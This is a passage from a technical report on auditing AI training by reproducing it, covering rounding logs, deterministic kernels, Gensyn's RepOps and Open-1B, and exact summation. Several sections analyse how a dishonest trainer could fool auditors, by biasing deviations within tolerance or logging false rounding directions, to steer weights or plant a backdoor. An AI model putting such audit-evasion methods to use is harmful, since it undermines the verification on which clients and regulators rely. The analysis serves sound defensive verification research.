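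Another problem with checking each step separately is that the auditor never measures the total deviation, because it starts each check from the state it accepted in the previous one, even if that state was slightly altered. Honest rounding errors vary in direction and partly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps if they are independent and training neither enlarges nor shrinks them. A dishonest trainer could make all its deviations point the same way, so that their total grows in proportion to the number of steps. In a run of 80,957 steps, like Open-1B's, it could move the weights about 285 times as far as honest errors of the same size per step would.

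How far the trainer can shift the final weights within the tolerance depends on the path the weights take during training. Suppose the auditor accepts deviations of up to 0.1 percent of each update. If all the honest updates had the same size and direction, the trainer could shift the final weights by 0.1 percent of the distance between the initial and final weights. If the updates went in random directions and mostly cancelled out, the trainer could shift them by about 28 percent of that distance. Real training lies somewhere between these extremes.

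Later training could undo some of the deviation, but it would mainly correct changes that make the model worse on the declared data. A backdoor has little effect on ordinary examples, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data removed theirs only slowly. Adam could make the problem worse by turning a small accepted error in a gradient into a much larger change in a weight.

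The attacks on inference do not show whether these deviations would be enough for a backdoor. Those attacks were meant to change one prediction in one forward pass, whereas a dishonest trainer could spread its changes over thousands of steps and would need them to last. A direct test would let an attacker alter every step of a training run within the measured tolerances, then check whether the finished model responds to a trigger. The test would also have to use 16-bit arithmetic, which requires wider tolerances and so would allow the attacker larger changes.

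## Recording rounding decisions so that an auditor can follow them

An auditor doesn't need a tolerance if it can reproduce the trainer's bits exactly. Srivastava and colleagues make this possible across different GPUs by having the trainer record which way it rounded certain values in a rounding log. The auditor rounds those values the same way, so honest runs end in identical weights and the two parties can compare hashes again.

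### Hiding the differences in extra digits

Both parties compute in 64-bit floating point, which has 53 significant bits compared with 24 in the 32-bit format. Adding numbers in a different order usually changes only the last few bits. After every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, they round each output to the nearest 32-bit number. Two results that differ only in their last bits nearly always round to the same number, so the next layer starts from identical inputs.

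Rounding fails to make two GPUs' results match only when the results fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers. One then rounds up and the other down, so a tiny difference becomes a full step of the 32-bit format and grows with further training. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded without logging the decisions, the weights on different GPUs still diverged.

To see what the log adds, suppose that 5, 6 and 7 are neighbouring 32-bit numbers and that two GPUs never differ by more than 0.1 when they apply the same layer to the same input. For each value between 5 and 6, the trainer writes one of three entries:

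```
5            5.3         5.5         5.7            6
|---ignore----|----down---|----up-----|---ignore----|
```

If the log records "up" or "down" and the auditor's own value would round the other way, the auditor rounds it in the logged direction. Otherwise it rounds as usual.

| Trainer's value | Log entry | Auditor's value | Auditor's own rounding | Number the auditor uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
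| 5.46 | down | 5.53 | 6 | 5 |
| 5.38 | down | 5.44 | 5 | 5 |
| 5.96 | ignore | 6.03 | 6 | 6 |

The log corrects the mismatch in the first row and changes nothing in the second. The third row shows why the trainer must not log every rounding direction. The trainer rounded 5.96 up to 6, but if it logged "up", the auditor would round its own value of 6.03 up to 7 instead of 6.

### Choosing the threshold

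The trainer therefore logs the rounding direction only if a value is more than a threshold τ away from the number it rounds to. In the example, τ is 0.3. Let s be the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, and d the largest difference between two GPUs' results for the same operation and input.

- If the two values lie on either side of a 32-bit number, as in the third row, the trainer's value is at most d away from that number. The trainer must write "ignore", so τ must be at least d.
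- If they lie on either side of a midpoint, as in the first row, the trainer's value is at most d from the midpoint and so at least s/2 − d from the number it rounds to. The trainer must log the direction, so τ must be less than s/2 − d.

Together, these give

d ≤ τ < s/2 − d,

which is possible only if d is less than a quarter of the spacing. Srivastava and colleagues state a looser condition, d < s and d < 2τ, which does not always work. With d = 0.1 and τ = 0.06, a trainer that gets 5.93 would log "up", and an auditor that gets 6.02 would wrongly move to 7. In practice they used thresholds of at least s/4 and treated s/4 as the upper limit on the divergence, which satisfies the lower bound on τ.

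The threshold τ is set separately for each type of layer. A program feeds random inputs to the layer on two types of GPU, collects the outputs that round in different directions, and searches for the largest τ at which the trainer would still have logged a rounding direction for all of them. A larger τ produces more "ignore" entries, and long runs of the same entry compress well.

The trainer also packs the entries tightly. Five three-way entries have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, which fit into the 256 values of one byte. With 0 for "down", 1 for "ignore" and 2 for "up", the entries c₁ to c₅ can become the number

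c₁ + 3c₂ + 9c₃ + 27c₄ + 81c₅.

Five entries fit in one byte if each is written as a base-3 digit, with 0 for down, 1 for ignore and 2 for up. The sequence ignore, ignore, down, up, ignore gives 1 + 3 + 0 + 54 + 81 = 139. This encoding takes 1.6 bits per entry, close to the minimum of 1.58 when the three values are equally likely.

### Trainer, auditor and judge

Srivastava and colleagues build the log into a dispute game based on TrueBit's. The trainer trains the model once and hashes the weights every k steps, and these hashes become the leaves of a Merkle tree. A suspicious client asks an auditor to challenge the trainer, who must then hand over the log, the randomness and the training settings.

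The auditor repeats the run with the log and builds its own tree. If the roots match, the trainer passes. If they don't, the two parties bisect to find two neighbouring leaves between which their runs diverge, and the auditor presents the paths to these leaves as evidence. The client can then refuse the model or take the dispute to the judge, who examines only the k steps between the leaves (5 in the timing tests). A client can hire several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose a trainer whose weights are incorrect.

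The client spends less than it would with Verde because it pays for a second run only when it wants an audit. However, the judge has to run whole training steps, and if its GPU differs from the trainer's, it also needs the rounding log for those steps. The published procedure hashes only the weights, so for a job that uses Adam, the leaves of the hash tree should also cover the optimizer state.

### Results and costs

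The experiments used the two jobs described earlier, training ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2. With the log, the trainer's and the auditor's weights matched exactly for every pairing of the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. The table gives the resources used per training step.

| | ResNet-50 (23M) | GPT-2 (117M) |
|---|---|---|
| Step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's step | 28 s | 11 s |
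| Auditor's step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log with one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Log after packing and zip compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor made | about 25 | about 21 |

In an unoptimized prototype, the method slowed the trainer by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor by 1.3 to 1.7. Srivastava and colleagues do not state whether the step in the first row ran in 32 or 64 bits. If it ran in 64 bits, the slowdown compared with ordinary training is larger than these factors. The method is still far faster than a cryptographic proof. Training and auditing took 6 seconds per step on a VGG-11 task, while the proof system Kaizen needed 22 minutes on a similar task.

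The auditor used only about one log entry in 18 million for ResNet-50 and one in 4 million for GPT-2, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which entries the auditor will need. Coarser rounding reduces the need for corrections because fewer rounding midpoints can fall between the trainer's value and the auditor's. When Srivastava and colleagues also set the last five bits of each 32-bit number to zero, the auditor made no corrections in their tests, and accuracy did not change. However, training took longer, and an auditor without a log could not recover from a mismatch.

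The ResNet-50 job has about 78,000 steps, so a log of the whole run would take up about 7.5 terabytes, compared with 92 megabytes for the model's weights. For GPT-2, Srivastava and colleagues calculate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage as the log, but they assume that it saves 2.78 gigabytes of weights after every step, and a trainer can save them less often.

This advantage also depends on the small batches in the experiment. The log grows with the number of values that the layers produce, and therefore with the number of tokens, while a checkpoint stays the same size. GPT-2's log takes about 39 kilobytes for each of the 512 tokens in a step. At the same rate, an Open-1B step with 4.7 million tokens would produce about 180 gigabytes, and the whole run on the order of 10 petabytes. Saving the full state after every step would take only 1.3 petabytes. A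 trainer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recreate the log for a segment when an auditor asks, because runs on the same type of GPU repeat exactly.

### What a dishonest trainer could do with the log

The auditor follows rounding instructions from a trainer it does not trust. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer that knows the auditor's GPU type in advance. Such a trainer can identify the n values for which the auditor will accept rounding in either direction, and choose a direction for each to produce up to 2ⁿ different models that would all pass the audit.

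They argue that the trainer could not use this freedom to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because it must still use the declared data and settings and can only choose among models that differ in some rounding directions. They support this with a comparison made without the log, in which changing the GPU type moved the weights by about 1.1 in Euclidean distance and the outputs by 0.26, while changing the data order moved the weights by 133 and the outputs by 5.3. They conclude that a client that would accept any random data order is unlikely to object to a model that differs only in its rounding.

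They also consider the number of possible models limited, because corrections are so rare. But 21 corrections per step over GPT-2's roughly 2,150 steps is about 45,000 corrections, which allows for 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ models. The trainer is limited instead because it can't easily predict how a rounding choice will affect the finished model without completing the training. If it completes 1,000 runs, it can deliver whichever model suits it best. That might be enough to select a weakness that varies between honest runs, as Chang and colleagues found jailbreak resistance does, but it is very unlikely to produce a response to one particular secret trigger.

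The comparison with data order is weaker evidence, because Srivastava and colleagues compared random orders. A client that accepts a random order has not agreed to one chosen to cause harm. Likewise, the average distance between honest runs does not limit what a trainer could achieve by deliberately choosing every rounding direction, especially if it found a better method than trial and error. Srivastava and colleagues leave what an adversary could do with the log to future research.

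The paper's argument also relies on a check that is missing from its published procedure. The auditor is supposed to copy a direction only when both parties' values are close to a midpoint, but the correction function never tests whether the auditor's value is. If the auditor gets 5.95, which rounds to 6, and the trainer falsely logs "down", the auditor will use 5. A dishonest trainer could do this to a large share of the 92 million values in a GPT-2 step instead of about 21. The auditor can prevent this by refusing any correction where its own value is more than d from the midpoint. It should also be suspicious if a step requires thousands of corrections.

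### When errors reach the coarser digits

Arun and colleagues object that rounding errors are not guaranteed to stay in the extra digits and can spread when large numbers cancel out. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2⁶⁰ + 1) − 2⁶⁰ equals 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁶⁰ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁶⁰, but (2⁶⁰ − 2⁶⁰) + 1 equals 1. Both results are already 32-bit numbers, so rounding to 32 bits leaves them unchanged and the trainer writes "ignore" in the log. The log therefore does not correct the difference, and an honest trainer would fail the audit.

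Such extreme sums are unlikely in a neural network, but the thresholds that Srivastava and colleagues found suggest that milder cancellation matters. Measured in 32-bit spacings, the threshold was 0.499 for two kinds of normalization layer, 0.465 for a linear layer and 0.305 for a convolution. The midpoint between two adjacent 32-bit numbers is 0.5 spacings from each, so the convolution threshold is 0.195 from the midpoint. If the search worked as described, a convolution output at that distance must have rounded the other way on another GPU, so the two results differed by at least 0.195 spacings. No threshold is valid once the difference reaches 0.25.

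The exact matches in the experiments show that this margin was enough for those two jobs. But the limit on the divergence comes from testing, and a longer run or a layer with longer sums has more chances to exceed it. The auditor could rerun a disputed operation on the trainer's type of GPU before accusing anyone, to see whether the hardware caused the mismatch.

Arun and colleagues also criticize the size of the log. They quote 18 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, but the experiment produced a log of that size with a model of only 117 million, which strengthens their point. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) also identify storage as the method's main overhead. Two of them, Boneh and Srivastava, helped develop the method.

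Arun and colleagues also object that most models now train in lower precision, which their RepOps library is meant to accommodate. The logging method only requires the parties to compute in a higher precision than the one they round to, so they could compute in 32 bits and round to 16 instead of computing in 64 and rounding to 32. Srivastava and colleagues did not test this combination. Mismatches would probably be more common, because 32-bit errors are larger relative to the spacing between 16-bit numbers than 64-bit errors are relative to the spacing between 32-bit numbers. Each additional mismatch would also give a dishonest trainer another choice.

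### Dependence on 64-bit hardware

The running time of the version that Srivastava and colleagues tested depends on how fast a GPU can compute in 64 bits. Scientific simulations need this precision but AI rarely does, and NVIDIA has cut back on 64-bit performance. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), the matrix units of an H100 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, those of a B200 40 trillion, and those of a B300 only about 1.2 trillion. In an 8-bit format, the B300 can do 5,000 trillion operations per second, about 4,000 times its 64-bit rate.

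Figures for the B200 vary. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026) cites an NVIDIA document that gives 37 trillion, and *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 44.8 trillion. With either figure, the steep drop comes with the B300. It also affects operations outside the matrix units, such as those in normalization layers. A B200 processing group can complete 64 additions in 64-bit precision per clock cycle, while a B300 group can complete two.

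For Open-1B, a full-size training step takes about 45,000 trillion operations, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. In 64-bit arithmetic on 48 GPUs running at maximum speed, that would take about 14 seconds with H100s, 24 seconds with B200s and 13 minutes with B300s. The real times would be longer, because training never reaches maximum speed and these figures leave out the logging. The actual run took about 30 seconds per step, so the method might be practical on H100s if storage were not a problem, but it would be far too slow on B300s.

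NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, partly reverses the decline. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) gives Rubin's 64-bit speed as 33 trillion operations per second, or 200 trillion for matrix multiplications emulated by splitting each number into several low-precision pieces. Emulation could suit the logging method, since the two parties' results only have to be close enough before rounding to satisfy the condition on d. Somebody would have to test whether the emulated operations meet that condition. Emulated multiplication doesn't speed up the other 64-bit operations in a training step.

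### Larger and distributed runs

Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work, and nobody appears to have published an extension of the logging method to larger models or to runs on many GPUs. In principle, the parties could treat a sum across GPUs like any other operation, adding the gradients in 64 bits, rounding the total and logging the direction of rounding. The log would have to refer to positions in the complete array so that an auditor with a different number of GPUs could use it. Sending gradients in 64 bits would double the traffic compared with 32 bits.

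Later reproductions of larger runs have used other methods. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reproduced 2,100 steps of LoRA fine-tuning bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It cites the logging method as earlier work but relies on deterministic 16-bit operations, and its auditor replays only selected parts of a job. Donaghy and colleagues used fixed-order operations for Open-1B's 48 GPUs, and Rhyner and colleagues use exact sums to get the same bits from AMD and NVIDIA hardware. Neither approach requires the trainer to store or send a rounding log.

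## Fixing the order of every operation

A trainer and an auditor don't need a rounding log if both carry out every rounded operation in the same order. Software can fix that order for one type of GPU, one software version and one parallelism layout, which makes training deterministic on that setup and may slow it by only a few percent. Software can also fix a single order for all hardware, which makes training bitwise reproducible across different hardware but has so far made it much slower.

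### Determinism on one kind of machine

PyTorch's deterministic mode uses versions of operations that give the same result on every run, and stops with an error if an operation has no such version. It also stops searching for the fastest settings for sums, because different settings can add the numbers in different orders. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, note that the guarantee covers only one release of PyTorch on one platform. With Intel's mathematics library, oneMKL, repeated runs likewise agree only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same, and Intel warns that fixing the instructions can more than halve the speed.

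Determinism can add much less overhead than that on GPUs. It slowed the Llama runs of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues by 1.6 to 8.2 percent, although the loss of bandwidth between GPUs could slow larger models more.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its language model DeepSeek-V4 deterministic. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library chooses a matrix multiplication kernel by unpublished rules that depend on the size of the arrays, so DeepSeek replaced it with its own library. In the backward pass, each processing unit on the GPU adds its results to a separate buffer instead of a shared total, and the program then adds the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek's compiler also leaves out optimizations that would change the rounding. Yang and colleagues write that DeepSeek's matrix multiplication reportedly matches or beats a standard fast method in most major cases, but they give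 no figure for the whole training run.

DeepSeek's system is also batch-invariant, meaning the result for one text does not depend on which other texts share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published batch-invariant kernels for inference in 2025. Each processing unit computes complete sums by itself in a fixed order, whatever the batch size. This makes matrix multiplication about 20 percent slower than with cuBLAS.

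Deterministic training requires more than batch invariance. In the forward pass, the result for a text normally depends only on that text and the weights, so a kernel can treat each text separately. But in the backward pass, the gradient of each weight is a sum over all the texts in the batch, so a deterministic training system also has to fix the order of addition across the batch.

Batch-invariant kernels also fail to give the same results when tensor parallelism splits a single sum among a different number of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by adding partial results in a binary tree. For eight of them, the order is

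((x₁ + x₂) + (x₃ + x₄)) + ((x₅ + x₆) + (x₇ + x₈)).

The grouping of the additions stays the same whether one GPU does them all, two GPUs each do one half of the tree, or four GPUs each add one pair. This works when the number of GPUs is a power of two.

In one test, Qwen3-8B answered competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. With ordinary kernels, it gave twelve different outputs per problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to an average of about eight, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to one. With both, responses took 22 to 63 percent longer than with ordinary kernels. The batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this increase and the tree-based ones for the rest.

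Zhang and colleagues also used their kernels in reinforcement learning. The program that generated the answers ran on four GPUs with tensor parallelism, while the training program used a different layout. Both calculated exactly the same probabilities. But the paper describes no kernels for the backward pass, so it does not show that two trainers with different layouts would get the same gradients.

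| Method | Results stay the same when | Covers the backward pass | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic settings | The same setup repeats the run | Yes, where deterministic versions exist | 1.6 to 8.2% slower training of a 7B model |
| DeepSeek-V4's training system | The same setup repeats the run, or the batch size changes | Yes | No figure for the whole run |
| Thinking Machines' kernels | The batch size changes | No | About 20% of matrix multiplication speed |
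| Tree-based kernels with batch-invariant ones | The batch size or number of GPUs changes | No | 22 to 63% longer response times |

Deterministic settings may be enough for a client that can find an auditor with the same type of GPU as the trainer. If the auditor and trainer also use the same software and layout, their hashes should match.

### One order for all hardware

The auditor may not have the same GPUs, though, especially if the audit takes place years later or relies on volunteers. Arun and colleagues say Microsoft's RepDL, from 2023, was the first open-source library they know of to produce the same bits on different machines by controlling the order of operations. RepDL also requires correct rounding, which means that a function such as an exponential must return the floating-point number nearest to the exact result. The exact result and the rounding rule determine that number,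 so it doesn't depend on how a particular chip calculates it.

Gensyn's RepOps library follows the same approach and extends it to the training of language models. Its method for multiplying two matrices A and B uses three nested loops:

```
for i = 1 to M:                 any order
    for j = 1 to N:             any order
        total = 0
        for k = 1 to K:         fixed order
            total = total + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
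        C[i][j] = total
```

Each pair (i, j) identifies one entry of the output matrix C. The entries don't depend on one another, so the GPU can compute them in any order and in parallel. Only the innermost loop adds numbers, and RepOps always runs it from the first term to the last.

The outer loops usually leave enough work for the GPU to do in parallel. If the output has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the GPU has almost 17 million separate sums to distribute among its processing units. A 256 by 256 output has only about 65,000 sums, and RepOps takes about three times as long as PyTorch to multiply matrices of that size.

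The trainer and the auditor have to add numbers in the same order, but they can choose one that is faster than first to last. Adding 4,096 numbers from first to last takes 4,095 additions, each of which has to wait for the one before it. In a balanced binary tree, the longest chain is only 12 additions. Yang and colleagues modified the compiler of Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, to enforce such a tree. Of the 27 kernels they tested on two types of NVIDIA GPU, 19 ran within 10 percent of their speed without a fixed order, and a few ran faster.

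The order of addition is only one of the details that RepOps has to control:

- **Fused multiply-add.** RepOps never uses the fused instruction, so every processor rounds the product and then the sum.
- **Subnormal numbers.** RepOps replaces these with zero on every machine, as Apple GPUs already do. Donaghy and colleagues describe this as a general principle, in which every machine has to copy the behaviour of the least capable one.
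- **Random numbers.** RepOps calculates the random number for position i directly from the seed and i. An ordinary generator works from an internal state that depends on what it has already produced. With a counter-based generator, the millionth number is the same whether one processor computes the whole list or a thousand processors share it.
- **Averages.** A CPU divides by 6 and rounds the result correctly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. The last bit can differ, so RepOps-based training multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal everywhere.

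### What RepOps costs in 32-bit arithmetic

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch on single NVIDIA GPUs, using 32-bit arithmetic. The table gives the extra running time.

| Task | T4 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66M parameters), inference | 74% | 84% |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama (1B), inference | 218% | 58% |
| Llama (1B), training | 374% | 67% |
| Llama (8B), inference | not tested | 98% |
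| Llama (8B), LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 126% |

With an overhead of 67 percent, a ten-hour job takes 16.7 hours, and with an overhead of 374 percent, it takes 47.4 hours. Arun and colleagues suggest that the T4 does so much worse on the Llama model because it is a smaller GPU with less memory and lower memory bandwidth. They attribute the high overhead of training DistilBERT to its small matrices and to several operations they had not optimized.

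For large matrix multiplications alone, the benchmarks show an overhead of about 35 percent on a T4 and 60 to 70 percent on an RTX 3090, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of less than 30 percent.

These tests covered neither training on several GPUs nor the lower-precision formats that most language models now use, and both make reproducibility harder.

Gensyn also uses RepOps in REE (Reproducible Execution Environment), a program for running trained models. Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain in *Introducing REE* that each run produces an answer and a receipt that ties the answer to the model, prompt and settings. Another person can check that nobody has altered the receipt, or repeat the run on different supported hardware and compare the answers. REE works with more than 40 open models, but it covers only inference, and the announcement gives no figures for its speed.

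### How Gensyn made Open-1B reproducible

Gensyn extended RepOps to a large training run with Open-1B, its 1.61-billion-parameter model. The run processed 400 billion tokens on six machines with eight H100s each. The training text came from four public collections. About 80 percent of it was web pages, and the rest was code, mathematics and science. Gensyn released the data, the training code, the checkpoints and a program for checking individual steps. It designed the program to run on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary CPUs.

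To repeat a step, the auditor needs to know which text the cluster processed in it. Donaghy and colleagues define the data as one long sequence of text segments, each with 4,096 input tokens. Random number generators that start from the training seed choose which collection supplies the next document and shuffle the files and documents within each collection. The number of GPUs does not affect the sequence.

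The training program fixes the order of the segments before dividing them among the GPUs. With R GPUs, segment m goes to GPU m mod R. Segment 50 goes to GPU 2 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 18 in a cluster of 32, but it has the same contents and belongs to the same training step in both cases. A small record of the position in the sequence lets a restarted run or an auditor continue from the right place.

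The cluster then has to add up the gradients in an order that a single device can copy. When one device adds the same gradients in an ordinary loop, its total agrees with that of NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, to about one part in 100 billion, but the bits differ. Donaghy and colleagues replaced NCCL's sums with their own. For most of the run, a training step worked like this:

1. Each GPU processed six small batches of 16,384 tokens, one after another, and added up their gradients.
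2. The eight GPUs in each machine exchanged their gradients. Each GPU took responsibility for a share of the weights and added the contributions for its share in order, from the first GPU to the eighth.
3. The machines combined their totals in pairs. If G₁ to G₆ are the totals from the six machines, the result was ((G₁ + G₂) + (G₃ + G₄)) + (G₅ + G₆).
4. The optimizer updated the weights.

The auditor's device does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, processing the first GPU's six batches, then the second's, and so on. It keeps a running total for the current machine and combines the totals of finished machines in the same pairs as the cluster did. It therefore needs to store only a few sets of gradients at once and can keep most of them on disk. Finally, it applies the optimizer and compares the hash of the resulting state with the published hash.

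The grouping of these sums depends on the size of the cluster, although the data order does not. So the auditor has to know how many machines and GPUs took part in each step, even though it uses only one device.

Gensyn checked hashes during the run itself. Engineering problems split training into seven parts. After each interruption, the cluster restarted from an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps and compared the new hashes with the earlier ones. This tested whether the cluster could reproduce its own results, but not whether different hardware could.

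### What Open-1B's reproducibility cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared the speed of RepOps with that of a well-optimized PyTorch version of the same model. The table gives the speeds in tokens processed per second.

| Version | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
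| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash of every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

The paper reports that the reproducible version, using RepOps in 8 bits without hashing, took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as PyTorch in 16 bits, depending on the number of machines. The version Gensyn used, which included hashing, took 6.7 times as long as PyTorch on six machines. When both used 16 bits, RepOps took 12.2 times as long as PyTorch on one machine and 8.8 times as long on six.

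The gap narrows with more machines partly because PyTorch lost more of its speed to the cluster's slow network. RepOps would probably compare less well on a cluster with a faster network.

The matrix units are probably the main reason RepOps does so much worse here than in the 32-bit tests. PyTorch uses them for most of the work in 16-bit training, but by default it doesn't use them for 32-bit matrix multiplication, so RepOps was being compared with a much slower baseline in those tests. A library that must produce the same bits on every GPU can't rely on matrix units for floating-point sums, because they round differently on different GPUs.

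Integers avoid this problem because adding them involves no rounding and gives the same total in any order. RepOps can therefore use the matrix units in 8-bit training. It converts the weights and inputs of most layers to 8-bit integers, multiplies them and adds the products as 32-bit integers. A sum of 16,384 products is at most about 268 million, well below the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion. The parts of the model still in floating point need the slower kernels.

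A typical step took 28 seconds, whereas PyTorch would have taken about 4.2. About six of the 28 seconds went into hashing the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state. The hashing was slow because the program first copied everything from the GPUs to the CPUs. Gensyn plans to hash on the GPUs instead, which it expects to remove nearly all of this time. Combining the gradients from different machines took another 2.6 seconds, so most of the remaining time went into the calculations on each GPU.

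At the speeds in the table, ordinary PyTorch would have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days and 4,700 GPU-hours, instead of 27.8 days and 32,000 GPU-hours. If a client gave the reproducible job to two trainers, as Verde requires, it would pay for almost 14 times as much GPU time as a single ordinary run takes. Arun and colleagues estimated a factor of less than ten from their 32-bit tests. If both trainers had the same type of GPU, the client could use deterministic PyTorch instead, and the two runs would take only about 2.2 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run, assuming determinism slowed each by 8 percent.

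At the end of training, the 8-bit Open-1B had a loss about 0.2 nats higher than the 16-bit PyTorch version, which used the same recipe and data order. This means it gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability, on a geometric average. The 8-bit format is the likely cause, since fixing the order of operations changes only small rounding errors. Gensyn did not do a full 16-bit RepOps run, which would have settled the question.

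Low precision also made training less stable. In an earlier attempt, part of the 8-bit backward pass returned gradients of zero, and the overall gradient slowly grew as other values compensated. In another, the program learned the spacing of the 8-bit values during training, which became so wide that rounding errors swamped the weights. Gensyn fixed this by recalculating the spacing from the weights at every step. The usual remedy is to round up or down at random, but every machine would then have to make the same random choices.

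Open-1B scored 50.1 on a standard set of ten language tasks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Most of that gap may have little to do with the number format, because OLMo was trained on ten times as much data. But Donaghy and colleagues give the slow software as one reason they used less data.

### Sharing the audit among volunteers

Few people could repeat the whole run, so Gensyn invites volunteers to share the work. The run produces a single hash, which by itself only identifies the final state. The paper says this hash proves the model was trained as declared, but proving that requires people to repeat all the steps that led to the final state.

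The paper gives no replay times for any device, but they can be estimated from training speed. A machine with eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second, so one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, and a laptop would need much longer. A segment of 100 steps, from one saved checkpoint to the next, would take the H100 about 25 hours, or twice that near the end of the run, when the batches were larger. All 810 segments would take about 21,000 GPU-hours.

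Gensyn's release makes a detailed audit possible, but it does not show that anyone outside the company has done one. There appears to be no public count of the steps that outsiders have checked.

Even a public count of successful repetitions could include false claims, because Gensyn publishes the expected hashes and a person could copy one without repeating the step. The project could make this harder by asking volunteers for the hash of an intermediate result that it has not published. A reported mismatch is easier to trust because other people can repeat the step and see whether they get it too.

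Donaghy and eight co-authors all work at Gensyn, which has a financial interest in the technology. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network whose AI-based decisions depend on REE. The network charges a fee on trades in its prediction markets and uses part of the money to buy back Gensyn's token. The company benefits if people believe that exact reproducibility is worth paying for. This interest does not explain the high overheads reported in the paper, since they are unfavourable to Gensyn's own product, but independent measurements would still be useful.

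The paper also calls RepOps proprietary. Auditors who run Gensyn's library without being able to inspect its code might reproduce an error or a hidden change in it, and their hashes would still match the published ones. An independent library that follows the same rules would provide a stronger check, and somebody could write one if Gensyn described every operation precisely enough.

### Could every training run work this way?

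Open-1B was one model with a fairly simple design, and a single company controlled all the software. Governments that wanted to monitor AI training by repeating it would have to require every run in a large group of data centers to be reproducible. Exact replay would fail if the training framework, mathematical libraries, communication software, compilers, custom kernels or data pipeline introduced any nondeterminism.

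Keeping operations reproducible could be a permanent burden. Some have no deterministic version, and companies cannot fix closed-source libraries themselves. An update to any component can change the results without warning. Yang and colleagues point out that even a new GPU driver can do this, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program starts. Operators would have to freeze their software or retest it after every change. The slowdown would affect harmless and forbidden work equally, which would give companies a reason to move their most important projects to computers outside the scheme.

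Whether the slowdown is prohibitive depends on the kind of reproducibility the rules require. At Open-1B's speeds, a group of 100,000 GPUs would do as much training as about 15,000 running ordinary software, which few companies would accept voluntarily. Requiring determinism only on the same hardware would slow training much less. Even the largest slowdown measured for the Llama model would leave the equivalent of about 92,000 GPUs, and inspectors could keep a set of each type of GPU to repeat selected steps. These measurements come from a single model on eight GPUs, so the slowdown for the largest runs is less certain.

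DeepSeek's example also suggests that trainers and auditors share some interests. The company made its training system deterministic though no rule required it. Repeatable runs make errors easier to find, and in reinforcement learning they can prevent harmful differences between the program that generates answers and the one that learns from them.

The maintenance problem is harder to dismiss, although the software would only need to stay fixed during each run. An operator could record the versions used in each run and install newer ones before the next. Inspectors would have to keep the old versions and suitable GPUs for as long as they might want to repeat the run.

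New tools may make updates easier to manage. Yang and colleagues worked out the order of addition in cuBLAS without access to its source code, and their own kernels matched its matrix multiplications bit for bit on three types of NVIDIA GPU, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. They also wrote a program that checks whether two compiled kernels are certain to give the same bits. A training company could use such a program to find changes before installing an update, but the program does not cover communication between GPUs or the order of the data.

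Nobody appears to have measured what it would cost to maintain reproducibility for years across many models and companies. The problem is smaller for a client that orders one model, because the client can specify the hardware, software versions and layout in the contract, and the trainer has to keep them unchanged only until the audit ends.

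## Exact sums and emulation of GPU arithmetic

The order of addition affects the result only because the computer rounds intermediate sums. If a program keeps every digit of a sum and rounds once at the end, every order gives the same bits, however the work is divided among GPUs. In the earlier example of 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴, the result would always be 1 + 2⁻²³.

### Wide accumulators

The mathematician Ulrich Kulisch proposed adding floating-point numbers in a fixed-point register wide enough that no bits are lost at either end. In a fixed-point register, the binary point stays in one place, so each bit always has the same place value. Yang and colleagues give the required width as 2,098 bits for adding 64-bit numbers and 4,288 bits for adding their products.

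The ExBLAS library uses this kind of accumulator. Rhyner and colleagues cite a test in which its matrix multiplication took up to 16 times as long as an ordinary one. Another library, ReproBLAS, cuts all the numbers at the same fixed positions and adds only the leading pieces, which fit without rounding. The total is slightly inexact but doesn't depend on the order of addition. Rhyner and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that ReproBLAS takes 1.2 to 1.6 times the ordinary running time, and note that it runs only on CPUs.

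Both libraries do the extra work for every sum, including those that ordinary addition would have got exactly right.

### Integers, and why their range is a problem

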